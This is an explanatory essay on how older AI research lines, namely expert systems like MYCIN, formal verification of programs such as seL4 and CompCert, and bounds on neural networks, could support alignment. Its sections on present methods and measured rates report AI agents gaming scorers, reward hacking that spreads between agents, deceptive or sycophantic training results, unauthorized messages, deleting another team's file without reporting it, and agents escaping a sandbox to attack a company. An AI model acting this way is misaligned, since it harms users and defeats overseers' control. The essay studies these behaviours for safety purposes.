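# Research lines sidelined by scaling that may matter again for AI alignment

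## What scaling is, what alignment needs, and how a research line falls out of use

Artificial intelligence (AI) dates from the 1950s, and for most of its history researchers worked on several different ways of building it. Over roughly the last fifteen years, one approach has displaced most of the others. Researchers train a large neural network on examples, then improve it mainly by adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), data and computing power. They call this scaling, and it has worked very well. It also drew attention away from older approaches in which people wrote down, in rules or formulas, what the machine should know and do. Some of those approaches had properties that people who worry about AI safety would now like to have back.

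A research line is a body of work that shares methods and a central claim about how to build or check AI systems. Five stand out. Expert systems (from 1965) store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and draw conclusions from them. Formal verification (from 1967) proves mathematically that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. Symbolic planning (from 1971) searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, using a written model of what each action requires and changes. Semantic parsing (from 1972) turns sentences into logical forms, which are formulas that express the sentences' meaning and that a computer can process. Causal modelling (from 1985) records what causes what, so that people can work out what would happen if they intervened to change one thing.

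All five lines work with objects that a person can read and a machine can check: rules, proofs, plans, formulas and diagrams. Large networks offer nothing quite like these. All five drew less attention as networks grew, but researchers have since taken them up again. Some of the renewed interest comes from safety research. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a list of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 people. It includes both formally verified code distilled from trained networks and verifiable models, some of them causal, of how an AI system affects its surroundings.

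### How developers train a large model

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a numerical strength, its weight. The network receives its input as numbers, each layer transforms what it receives from the previous one, and the last layer produces the output. In pre-training, the long first stage of training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. With text, the network usually has to predict what comes next. When the prediction is off, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

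Developers then post-train the model by giving it good answers to imitate, or by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. The reward may come from people's preferences or, where possible, from an automatic check, as in mathematics and programming. Finally, they connect the model to ordinary software that lets it browse, write files and send messages. This makes it an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. For most of the past decade, the gains in capability came from larger training runs. Bengio and colleagues found that by early 2026 a growing share came from post-training and from giving models more computing power when they are used.

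Developers write instructions, sample answers and criteria for reward, but most of this is used to adjust the model's weights, a huge table of numbers in which no entry means "keep clients' papers confidential". The model reads some instructions afresh each time, but the weights still determine what it does with them. Song and colleagues note that researchers cannot inspect a model's goals directly, and that models' behaviour fits coherent principles only some of the time.

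The intermediate reasoning that newer models write out before they answer is useful, but it is not a reliable record of how they reached the answer, so it may not reveal their goals. Song and colleagues cite models that took an answer from a hint they should have ignored but presented a logical argument for it.

### What alignment asks for

Alignment means making AI systems act in line with the behaviour, goals and values that people intend. Song and colleagues add that current work concentrates on behaviour, which is understandable because that is the part people can observe.

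An office agent at a professional firm might read the mail, prepare documents and send them out under the rule "every client file needs a partner's approval before it is sent". Users have reported breaches of roughly this kind. Reward Hacking in the Wild's web page *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects users' public complaints about agents. It lists 3,607 unverified incidents, 73 of which an AI classifier labelled as unauthorized communication. Nobody knows how many runs went without incident, so the count doesn't show how often such breaches happen.

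The firm's partners might want three different things from this agent. Interpretability is the degree to which people can tell from a system's inner workings why it does what it does. If the agent holds a file back, for example, interpretability would help the partners find out whether it did so because the approval was missing or because the file was long. Verifiability is the degree to which people can prove that a system has a stated property in every case covered by the assumptions. Oversight is people's ability to inspect, question and correct what the system does. A firm can have one of these without the others. For instance, a partner who reads every outgoing message has plenty of oversight but doesn't know what goes on inside the model.

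A proof needs something definite to prove, and that is the job of a specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what a system must or must not do. For the office rule it might run:

∀f ∀t [ Sent(f, t) → ∃p ∃s ( Partner(p) ∧ Approved(p, f, s) ∧ s < t ) ]

The formula means that for every file f and time t, if the system sends f at t, then some partner p approved f at an earlier time s. Song and colleagues use "specification" more loosely, for any specific definition of desired behaviour. They distinguish verification, which checks whether the builders built the system right, from validation, which checks whether they built the right system. The formula is easier to verify than to validate, because it still holds if a partner approves a draft and the agent then rewrites half of it under the same file name, or if the agent pastes the contents into a chat message that does not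 count as sending a file. The specification gap is the difference between what a specification literally requires and what its author meant.

Two more terms, sound and complete, describe the checking. Suppose the firm installs a small program, a gate, between the agent and the mail server, and the gate checks for an approval before it lets a file out. The gate is sound if it never accepts something wrong, so it never releases an unapproved file. It is complete if it always finds an answer when one exists, so it finds the approval whenever a partner has given one. A gate that blocks every file is sound but useless. A gate that checks only the official register, and misses the email in which a partner wrote "fine, go ahead", is sound but incomplete. Soundness usually matters more for safety, but incompleteness is also a problem, because staff who have had three approved files held up may well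 switch the gate off.

### What present methods provide

Training on human feedback provides a kind of oversight, because people correct what they see. Bengio and colleagues call it an effective way to teach models beneficial behaviour, but warn that optimising too hard for human approval can make models deceptive or sycophantic. In the office, a rater who cannot tell a real approval from an invented one rewards the agent for looking compliant. The method also doesn't make the model easier to interpret, and it provides no proof of how the model will behave in cases the raters never saw.

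Behavioural tests show what a model did in chosen situations. Many are benchmarks, which are shared tasks with a fixed dataset and a score that ranks systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists the gaming of results among their recurrent flaws. Good tests help people decide whether to release a model, but Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that when a company reports good alignment scores, outsiders can hardly tell whether training taught the model to game the tests.

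The study of model internals aims directly at interpretability, and has so far achieved it only in part. Researchers look for patterns inside the network that correspond to concepts such as deception, then try to monitor or alter them. Bengio and colleagues think this monitoring can be an efficient way to detect deception, but find current methods neither robust nor reliable. Song and colleagues still list outperforming methods that look only at a model's inputs and outputs as a goal for these techniques.

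Present methods have the least to offer on verifiability. Formal verification can give a complete guarantee under stated assumptions, but Song and colleagues say it cannot yet support strong assurances about how the most advanced models behave. They see nearer-term uses in proving properties of the code that AI writes and of the software that contains the AI, such as the gate in the office.

### What a measured rate tells, and what a proof tells

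A result from December 2026 shows how far testing can go. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, covers how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan has published it for 20 models. The company keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%.

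This information is very useful to a firm choosing an agent, and no existing proof could provide it. The measurement covers the whole model doing something like a real job. It also catches misconduct that nobody thought to forbid in a formula, whereas a verified gate on outgoing mail, for example, would not have helped the team that lost its file.

It is a mistake to read a low breach rate as a guarantee, because even rare breaches become likely over enough files. Suppose, for illustration, that the office agent breaks the approval rule with probability p on each file, independently of the others. The chance of at least one breach in n files is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.8%, the chance over a hundred files is about 55%. A thousand runs without a breach would show, at 95% confidence, only that p is below about 0.3%. To show that p is below one in a million, the firm would need about three million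 clean runs. Gray Swan's own figures are fairly noisy, with Faisal giving a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%.

Those sums also assume that conditions stay the same and that one breach does not lead to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) gives good reason to doubt both assumptions. In 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, 33% of agents cheated in the first round when the record they shared with teammates was empty. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A rate measured in one setting may therefore not hold in an office full of agents that read one another's work.

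Detecting cheating usually depends on human inspection or another AI model. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, considers both potentially unreliable and instead plants loopholes in the tasks whose use a program can detect automatically. The UK AI Security Institute used an automated monitor for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and treats its cheating figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. The US standards agency NIST gives a similar caution about its own counts.

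A proof about the gate has none of these problems. If the gate provably satisfies the formula, it does so for every file and every trick the agent might try, and the proof still holds when the firm replaces the agent with next year's model, because it concerns only the gate. The guarantee depends on the assumptions that all outgoing files pass through the gate and that the agent cannot write approvals into the register itself. Such assumptions sometimes fail. Faisal recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped an enclosure that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The proof also doesn't cover the agent's own conduct. The partners would still want to know whether it tries to get around the gate once a year or forty times a day, and they would have to measure that rate.

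### Four ways to fall out of use

Researchers often abandon a line of work that nobody has shown to be wrong. Suppose the firm once ran its approvals on a system of hand-written rules and later dropped it. At least four things could have happened.

| Outcome | What happened to the line | How it would look in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Evidence showed its central claim to be false | The supplier claimed that 200 rules would cover every file, and files kept arriving that no rule covered |
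| Outscored | It lost on benchmarks while its other claimed advantages stood or went untested | A neural network sorted files more accurately, and nobody compared how well staff could find out why either system had held a file |
| Priced out | It worked, but cost too much human labour to spread | Each new branch needed a specialist for six months to write its rules |
| Absorbed | Larger models or ordinary software took over its task | The document software now checks for approvals, and nobody thinks of that as AI |

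To tell these apart, one has to ask what the research line's central claim was, what evidence people brought against it, and whether that evidence bore on the claim. People tend to skip the last question. For example, Bengio and colleagues observe that deep learning has proved very effective at tasks that were hard for earlier symbolic and rule-based methods. This is strong evidence against the claim that hand-written rules would be enough to recognise faces, but it has no bearing on whether a proof covers every case or whether a doctor can follow a chain of rules.

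Applying the test takes judgement, mostly about which claim was central. After a programme fails, its defenders tend to understate what it claimed and its critics tend to overstate it, so the fairest source is what its advocates wrote before the evidence against it appeared. Many lines also made more than one claim. If evidence refuted a line's claim about performance but not its claim about transparency, a single label for the whole line would be misleading.

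Calling a research line "outscored" also doesn't imply that it had merit. If users mainly wanted accuracy, a lower score was a good reason to switch, and an advantage that nobody tested may not exist. "Priced out" is probably the least permanent of the four, because those lines needed too much human labour, and language models can now do some of that labour.

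## 1965–1990: expert systems and programs that could say why

The earliest expert systems came from Stanford University. One of them, DENDRAL, identified chemical structures from mass spectrograms. Newell dates its origins to the mid-1960s in his *Foreword* to a 1984 book about the Stanford work. In 1972 a Stanford team began MYCIN, which advised doctors on treating blood infections and meningitis, often before the laboratory had identified the organism responsible.

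In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the same book, MYCIN's builders explain that they wanted to see how close a program could get to expert performance by using rules. They also assumed that doctors would not take advice from a program they could not examine, so they made MYCIN able to explain its advice. MYCIN performed well, but its explanations were less complete than they first appeared.

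### How MYCIN reasoned

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted mainly of about 500 production rules. Each rule has a premise, which lists conditions, and a conclusion to draw when they hold. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) includes a simple example: if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test) and round, there is strong evidence (0.8, where the maximum is 1) that it is *Neisseria*.

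The builders kept these rules separate from the inference engine, the program that applies them. The engine contained no medical knowledge, so an expert could change a rule without anyone rewriting the program. The team later replaced the medical rules with new ones and used the same engine for lung tests, electronics and tax advice.

The engine used backward chaining, starting from a question and working back to the facts it needed. To identify the organism causing an infection, it collected every rule with a conclusion about the organism's identity. Each unsettled condition in those rules became a new question, for which the engine again collected rules. When it had no rule to settle a condition, it asked the doctor. It tried every relevant rule, even after one had succeeded, because most rules supplied only partial evidence.

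### One step of a consultation

Suppose an adult patient has bacterial meningitis, takes corticosteroids and is an alcoholic, and the laboratory has not yet found the organism. Two rules printed by Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, then fire. Rule 543, about steroids, gives the bacterium *E. coli* a certainty factor of 0.4. Rule 535, about alcoholism, gives it 0.2. A certainty factor is a number for how much a piece of evidence strengthens a conclusion, and MYCIN combined two positive factors a and b like this:

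a + b(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.52

The first rule leaves a gap between the conclusion and certainty, and the second closes a fifth of it. The order of the rules doesn't matter, because the expression equals 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). This is also the probability that at least one of two independent events happens, so the formula overstates the support for a conclusion when two pieces of evidence overlap. Ten rules worth 0.1 each would raise a conclusion to 0.65, even if all ten reflected the same fact.

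MYCIN's certainty factors did not need to be exact. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a test in which the team reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every factor in the rules to a multiple of 0.2. The recommended drugs did not change in any of them. When the team allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the drugs changed in three cases. Inexact factors could still lead to a suitable drug because one drug often works against many organisms. For harder tasks, Heckerman and Shortliffe's *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* shows that networks grounded in probability theory overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

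A doctor using MYCIN could interrupt a consultation by typing WHY. In a session that Clancey reproduces, MYCIN asks whether the patient, J. Smith, is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN displays the rule it is trying to apply, which would determine whether Smith is immunosuppressed. A second WHY brings up the rule above it, about whether Smith has received steroids, and a third leads to rule 543 and the organisms causing the infection. The doctor then answers no to the original question, and later asks how MYCIN concluded that Smith had not received steroids. MYCIN cites rule 395 and traces the conclusion back to the doctor's answer. During a consultation, users could type HOW to ask how MYCIN had reached a conclusion. In an example from Scott and colleagues, a user asked how MYCIN had established a staining result, and it replied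 "You said so" and gave the number of the question.

In the Smith session, MYCIN never asked the doctor about steroids. It inferred from the answer about weakened defences that Smith had taken none. A doctor who knew that Smith was taking steroids could have used the trace to see exactly which rule had gone wrong.

### A blinded test against specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with clinicians on ten cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases from a county hospital's records, looking for difficult and varied ones. The researchers collected ten prescriptions for each case: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and one each from seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing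 who had written them or that a computer was involved.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 0 |
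| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN came first, but it beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, and Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the study's main limitation. The result supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the specialists, for one disease and from case summaries that people had prepared, but it doesn't show that MYCIN was better. Scores were low for everyone partly because the judges disagreed with each other. In the three cases where MYCIN did not get approval from a majority of judges, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and many judges wanted other drugs or a combination.

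No hospital used MYCIN routinely. Its builders planned a trial on the wards but dropped it because they expected doctors to reject the program for what *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* calls "mundane reasons". Doctors were mostly satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a terminal and type answers to 50 or 60 questions, many about laboratory results that another Stanford computer already held. When MYCIN's computer was busy, this could take up to an hour. The project was also losing its infectious disease experts and its medical funding. The team stopped developing the medical rules in 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made them badly out of date.

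### How much the explanations explained

MYCIN's explanations were accurate because the English rule on the screen was a direct translation of the code that the engine ran. The reasoning that language models write out is not guaranteed to match the computation that produces their answers.

Clancey found the limits of these explanations when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. His best-known example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule did not include this reason, so MYCIN could show that it had applied the rule but not why the rule was right. A doctor who knows the reason can judge when to break the rule and prescribe the drug anyway, because discoloured teeth are better than a fatal infection.

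The trace also revealed little about strategy. The order of MYCIN's questions often depended only on the order in which people had entered the rules. The certainty factors were hard to interpret too. The rule writers gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients because it often kills and resists common antibiotics, so a doctor could not tell how much of the number reflected likelihood and how much reflected danger.

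These explanations therefore described well what the program had done, but left the reader to judge whether the underlying medicine was sound. That made them more useful to a specialist than to a student. Explanations like these would still improve oversight, because a supervisor who can find the faulty rule can correct it.

Part of what was missing could have been added. Clancey wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by linking each to a step in the course of an infection. He also began rebuilding the rule base to make its strategy explicit. This took many hours with the original rule writers, who had to work out what their own rules were for. Physicians often could not say why a rule they followed was correct. Ten years later, *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) described such justifications as after-the-fact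 accounts of a design, which help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

### The price of rules

MYCIN's builders called knowledge acquisition the critical bottleneck. Specialists rarely have their knowledge ready as rules, so a knowledge engineer had to interview them, draft rules, run cases and revise. The team tried to do without the engineer but largely failed. Specialists also disagreed, and the best remedy the team found was to put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent.

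Commercial use showed how hard expert systems were to maintain. Digital Equipment Corporation's R1, later called XCON, was one of the period's most celebrated successes. It checked that customers' minicomputer orders included all the necessary parts and worked out how the parts fitted together. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. It still performed satisfactorily, but its maintainers found it increasingly hard to change.

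These systems also contained no knowledge outside their subject. The computer scientist John McCarthy once entered a male patient's sample into MYCIN as amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, and MYCIN accepted it. To address this problem, Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984, a project to write down common sense in formal logic for use in any subject. Adding enough rules would solve the problem if the only trouble was that there were too few.

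Lenat and Gary Marcus made the case for Cyc again in 2023, in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. They listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, and argued that explicit knowledge could supply many that language models lacked. For example, people can audit a long argument in Cyc step by step and see where each piece of knowledge came from. They proposed combining Cyc's approach with language models. The point about auditing is strong, and such an audit shows more than MYCIN's traces did because it includes the source of the knowledge. But an auditable argument may still rest on a false premise, and Lenat and Marcus did not test whether people catch more errors this way. Four decades of writing down knowledge also failed to give Cyc the broad common sense it was meant to have, while language models learned much of it from ordinary text.

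### Why the boom ended

Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985. Companies sold "shells", inference engines without rules, but customers wanted systems that already contained the knowledge for their industry, and that knowledge was the expensive part. By the end of the decade expert systems had a reputation as a failed technology. Critics objected that they were brittle, lacked common sense, could not learn, handled uncertainty badly, and cost too much to build and maintain. Senator adds that many systems handled only a small part of the user's job, such as diagnosis, which takes up little of a doctor's working day.

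Several of these objections were about how much work it took to build and maintain the rules. The complaint about learning was largely one of these, since the DENDRAL group had already built Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned production rules from data. The early learning methods were too limited to replace interviews with experts. Poor handling of uncertainty was a fault in one component, which researchers later improved.

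Brittleness is a more fundamental problem, because adding rules extends what a system can handle but still leaves a limit. Clancey describes cases of meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides* in the San Francisco Bay Area, among people who had not visited the inland valley where the fungus lives. Unusual winds had carried it to them. A doctor who understands how the infection spreads can make sense of these cases, but a rule based on travel to the valley cannot account for them. The rule writers could add a rule about wind, but only after somebody had thought of it.

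MYCIN's evaluation supported the claim that rules can match specialists on a narrow, well-chosen task, but the wider hope that people could write enough rules for open-ended situations has fared badly. Cost mostly ended the expert system as a commercial product, and its techniques then passed into ordinary software. Senator notes that rule processing became a feature of Oracle and other database systems, which already held the records businesses needed, and that shells moved onto personal computers. Research money went to more specific applications, and the field later turned to benchmarks.

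### Language models as rule writers

MYCIN's team considered a program that would extract rules from medical articles. They dropped the idea because simplifying the articles enough for a 1970s program to read seemed as much work as writing the rules by hand. Language models can read the articles without that simplification, and researchers have begun to test how well they extract rules.

In *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025), researchers questioned a language model with prompts designed by an expert and turned its answers into facts and relations in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The resulting expert systems ran and answered queries without errors. This shows that a model can write usable rules, but false rules can also run without errors, so the method includes a stage where an expert checks the content.

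*RuleChef* (2026) compares rules that a language model helps to write and people can edit with other methods of finding identifying details in documents that need to be anonymised. The rules beat all the other systems on details with a recognisable form. On harder types they did worse than a language model prompted to do the task directly, although they had the highest precision of any system, meaning that the smallest share of what they flagged was wrong. The rules may still be worth using where a wrong decision must be traceable, but perhaps not for anonymising court records, where a missed name can do more harm than an unnecessary deletion.

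The largest of these rule bases comes from *GUIDE* (2026), a system that extracted 3,896 rules from 115 business documents, nearly eight times as many as MYCIN had. That comparison somewhat overstates the achievement, because the documents already contained the knowledge in writing. Staff who normally do this work by hand estimated that it takes two to three days, and the system cut that time by roughly a factor of ten. The researchers put the hallucination rate at 3.2%, which would mean about 125 invented rules if it applies to each rule equally. The system approved 71.4% of the rules automatically and sent the rest to people for review. Most of these covered the main case but missed the exceptions, so somebody who knows the exceptions still has to supply them.

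## 1967–2022: proving programs correct, and the first proofs about neural networks

Programmers, like people who write rules for expert systems, tend to cover the main case and miss the exceptions. They usually look for their mistakes by testing. In formal verification, they instead try to prove that the program is correct. Leroy's *How can we reason about software* (2021) traces the field to three papers, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. It took until 2009 for a team to prove a complete general-purpose operating-system kernel correct.

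### Proving a loop correct

Floyd labeled the steps of a flowchart with statements of what must be true when the program reaches them. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* applied the idea to program text. He wrote P {Q} R to mean that if the precondition P is true before the program Q starts, the postcondition R will be true when Q finishes. His example, which uses only nonnegative whole numbers, divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving the quotient in q and the remainder in r.

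```
r := x
q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y
    q := 1 + q
```

If x is 17 and y is 5, r falls from 17 to 12, 7 and 2 while q rises from 0 to 3, giving the correct remainder and quotient. The postcondition, which must hold for all inputs, is x = r + y × q and r < y. Proving it requires a loop invariant, a statement that is true when the loop begins and remains true after every pass. Here the invariant is x = r + y × q.

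| Step | What is true afterwards | Why |
|---|---|---|
| r := x | x = r | r now has the value of x |
| q := 0 | x = r + y × q | y × 0 is 0, so the invariant holds at the start |
| The test y ≤ r succeeds | x = r + y × q and y ≤ r | Testing changes no values |
| r := r − y | x = r + y × (1 + q) | r is smaller by y, and one more y makes up for it |
| q := 1 + q | x = r + y × q | The new q is the old 1 + q, so the invariant holds again |
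| The test fails and the loop ends | x = r + y × q and r < y | The invariant still holds, and y ≤ r is false |

The proof works for any number of passes through the loop, because each pass preserves the invariant. Hoare's fully formal version has twelve lines, and he called it "excessively tedious".

The theorem is weaker than it looks. It covers only runs that finish, so it holds even when y is 0 and the program subtracts 0 forever. To prove that the program finishes, one must add the precondition y > 0 and show that r shrinks on every pass but cannot fall below zero. A program that ignored its input and set x, q and r to 0 and y to 1 would also satisfy the postcondition, since 0 = 0 + 1 × 0 and 0 < 1, so the specification should also require x and y to keep their original values. Hoare described his postcondition as necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

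Hoare expected proofs of serious programs to stay rare until much better tools existed. He thought proving programs correct would eventually be worth the effort, because testing often took more than half of a project's time and an error could crash an aeroplane. Once people had proved the program, the compiler and the hardware correct, he wrote, only the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence in the results.

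### The objection that nobody would read the proofs

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that this would never happen. They pointed out that a published proof is not enough to convince mathematicians, who explain the theorem to colleagues, referee it, find other proofs of it and use it in their own work, catching mistakes in the process. Even so, a faulty proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years.

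Proofs about programs don't get this treatment, because they are long, shallow and dull. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". Nobody will read the 20,000 lines, so the programmer has to take them on faith. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that the verifier would never return "VERIFIED" for any real program.

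They also objected that somebody has to translate an informal idea of what a program should do into a formal specification, and that no proof covers this step. Real specifications are also long and keep changing. The French national railway's payroll, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. De Millo and colleagues saw no reason why a proof should survive a change to a single line of code. They added that nobody had yet verified a working system, not even one that printed cheques.

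The paper found receptive readers. Allan Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, wrote to the journal to thank its authors for explaining why he need not look for formal proofs of his programs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote in to disagree. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor*, he credited the paper with excellent observations but complained that it offered a choice between ignoring verification and accepting an unrealistic view of it. He conceded that quite a few people did hold that unrealistic view.

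The argument about reading depends on the assumption that a person has to read a proof to trust it. Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof, made that assumption much less plausible. In the proof assistant Coq, users call search procedures to fill in tedious steps. These procedures can be complicated and unreliable because a much smaller program, the kernel, checks whatever they produce and should reject the proof if they make a mistake. People therefore need to examine the kernel, which every proof reuses, and the statement of the theorem.

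The kernel can have bugs too. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, including one that let users prove a contradiction. They consider it very unlikely that somebody would exploit such a bug by accident and not notice. That seems right for people who want their proofs to be correct, but an adversary might exploit one on purpose. Proof assistants thus answer the objection about unread proofs fairly well, but they don't check the informal step from what people want to what the specification states.

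### Two real systems and what they cost

Two projects provided the best evidence against the prediction that nobody would verify a working system. One was seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine the rest of the system. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's C code follows its specification. The other was CompCert, a compiler that translates C into the machine-level instructions a processor runs. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes the proof that CompCert preserves the meaning of the programs it translates.

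| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code | 14 translation steps through 8 intermediate languages |
| Proof | 200,000 lines, in the proof assistant Isabelle | 50,000 lines of Coq by 2011, about 100,000 by 2018 |
| Human effort | About 20 person-years for the proof and 2.2 to build the kernel | 4 person-years by 2011, 6 by 2018 |
| Left unproved at first | C compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management, hardware | Parser, printing of assembly code, assembler, linker |

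The CompCert figures come from Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011) and the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the proof covers 7,500 lines of the kernel's C code and would make a stack of paper half a metre high. It has about 27 lines for each verified line of code, compared with the 67 that De Millo and colleagues had imagined.

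Klein and colleagues described seL4 at three levels: an abstract specification of what each operation does, a detailed design, and the C code. They then proved that the code does only what the abstract specification allows, whatever programs the user runs, including malicious ones. Under the stated assumptions, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop. Most of the work went into invariants like the one in the division loop. The kernel needed more than 150, and each of its operations had to preserve them.

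The proof was also very effective at finding bugs. Before the team began proving the C code in earnest, student projects and a port to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects. Verification uncovered another 144. Many were simple slips, but some could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, the interrupt controller used the code 0xFF to signal that there was nothing to report, but one part of the kernel checked for a different value.

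De Millo and colleagues were partly right about the effort that changes require. One new operation took a day to design and build and less than a week to verify, and small optimisations also took little effort. But a large set of features that affected the whole kernel took 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify, compared with several months to build. The effort depended mostly on how many invariants the change disturbed.

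*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, later filled some of the gaps. It extended the proof to the kernel's binary code, so users no longer had to trust the C compiler, and proved that the kernel enforces its access controls. People still had to check informally that the specification described what they wanted. Trustworthy Systems compares a specification to a contract, in which the customer may have said something they did not mean.

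### Testing a compiler that came with a proof

CompCert's theorem covers every program in the subset of C that the compiler accepts. If compilation succeeds and the source program does nothing undefined (such as reading past the end of an array), the compiled program behaves as the source program should. Leroy remarks that a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem. People have to use CompCert to find out whether it accepts the programs they care about.

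*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) provided an unusually good test of the proof's practical value. The researchers, at the University of Utah, built Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one compiler's version produced a different output from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong.

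Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert at first, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert had six mistranslation bugs in the part that reads C code, which nobody had verified. Two more arose, even though the proof was valid, because the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction.

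In the middle of the compiler, which rearranges programs to make them faster, Yang and colleagues found 49 bugs in GCC, 75 in LLVM and none in CompCert. After the front-end fixes, they used about six years of processor time to look for mistranslations in CompCert's development version and found none. Csmith did not generate some features of C, including floating-point arithmetic, so these results do not cover the whole language. They still provide a very clear comparison between proof and ordinary engineering. Even *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), a post on the blog of Richard Lipton, one of the three critics from 1979, quotes the result.

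Monniaux and Boulmé reached a similar conclusion a decade later. The problems they discuss were all outside the verified parts of CompCert, mostly in the code that expands and prints the final instructions. They recommend checking the formal description of the processor against real processors. Hoare's hope that only the electronics would limit confidence was too optimistic, since errors can also occur in the specification and in whatever people leave unproved.

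### Putting bounds on a neural network

A trained network is also a program, and its operations are simple. It multiplies, adds and applies a fixed function to each neuron's result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise.

The cheapest way to prove something about such a network is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network in place of single numbers. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons:

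h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), output = h₁ + h₂

Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so both h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 1]. Adding these ranges puts the output in [0, 2]. This bound is sound, because the output can never leave it, but it is twice as wide as necessary. The output equals the absolute value of x, so it lies in [0, 1]. An output of 2 would require both neurons to equal 1, so x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. If the specification required the output to stay below 1.5, the network would comply, but interval arithmetic could not prove it.

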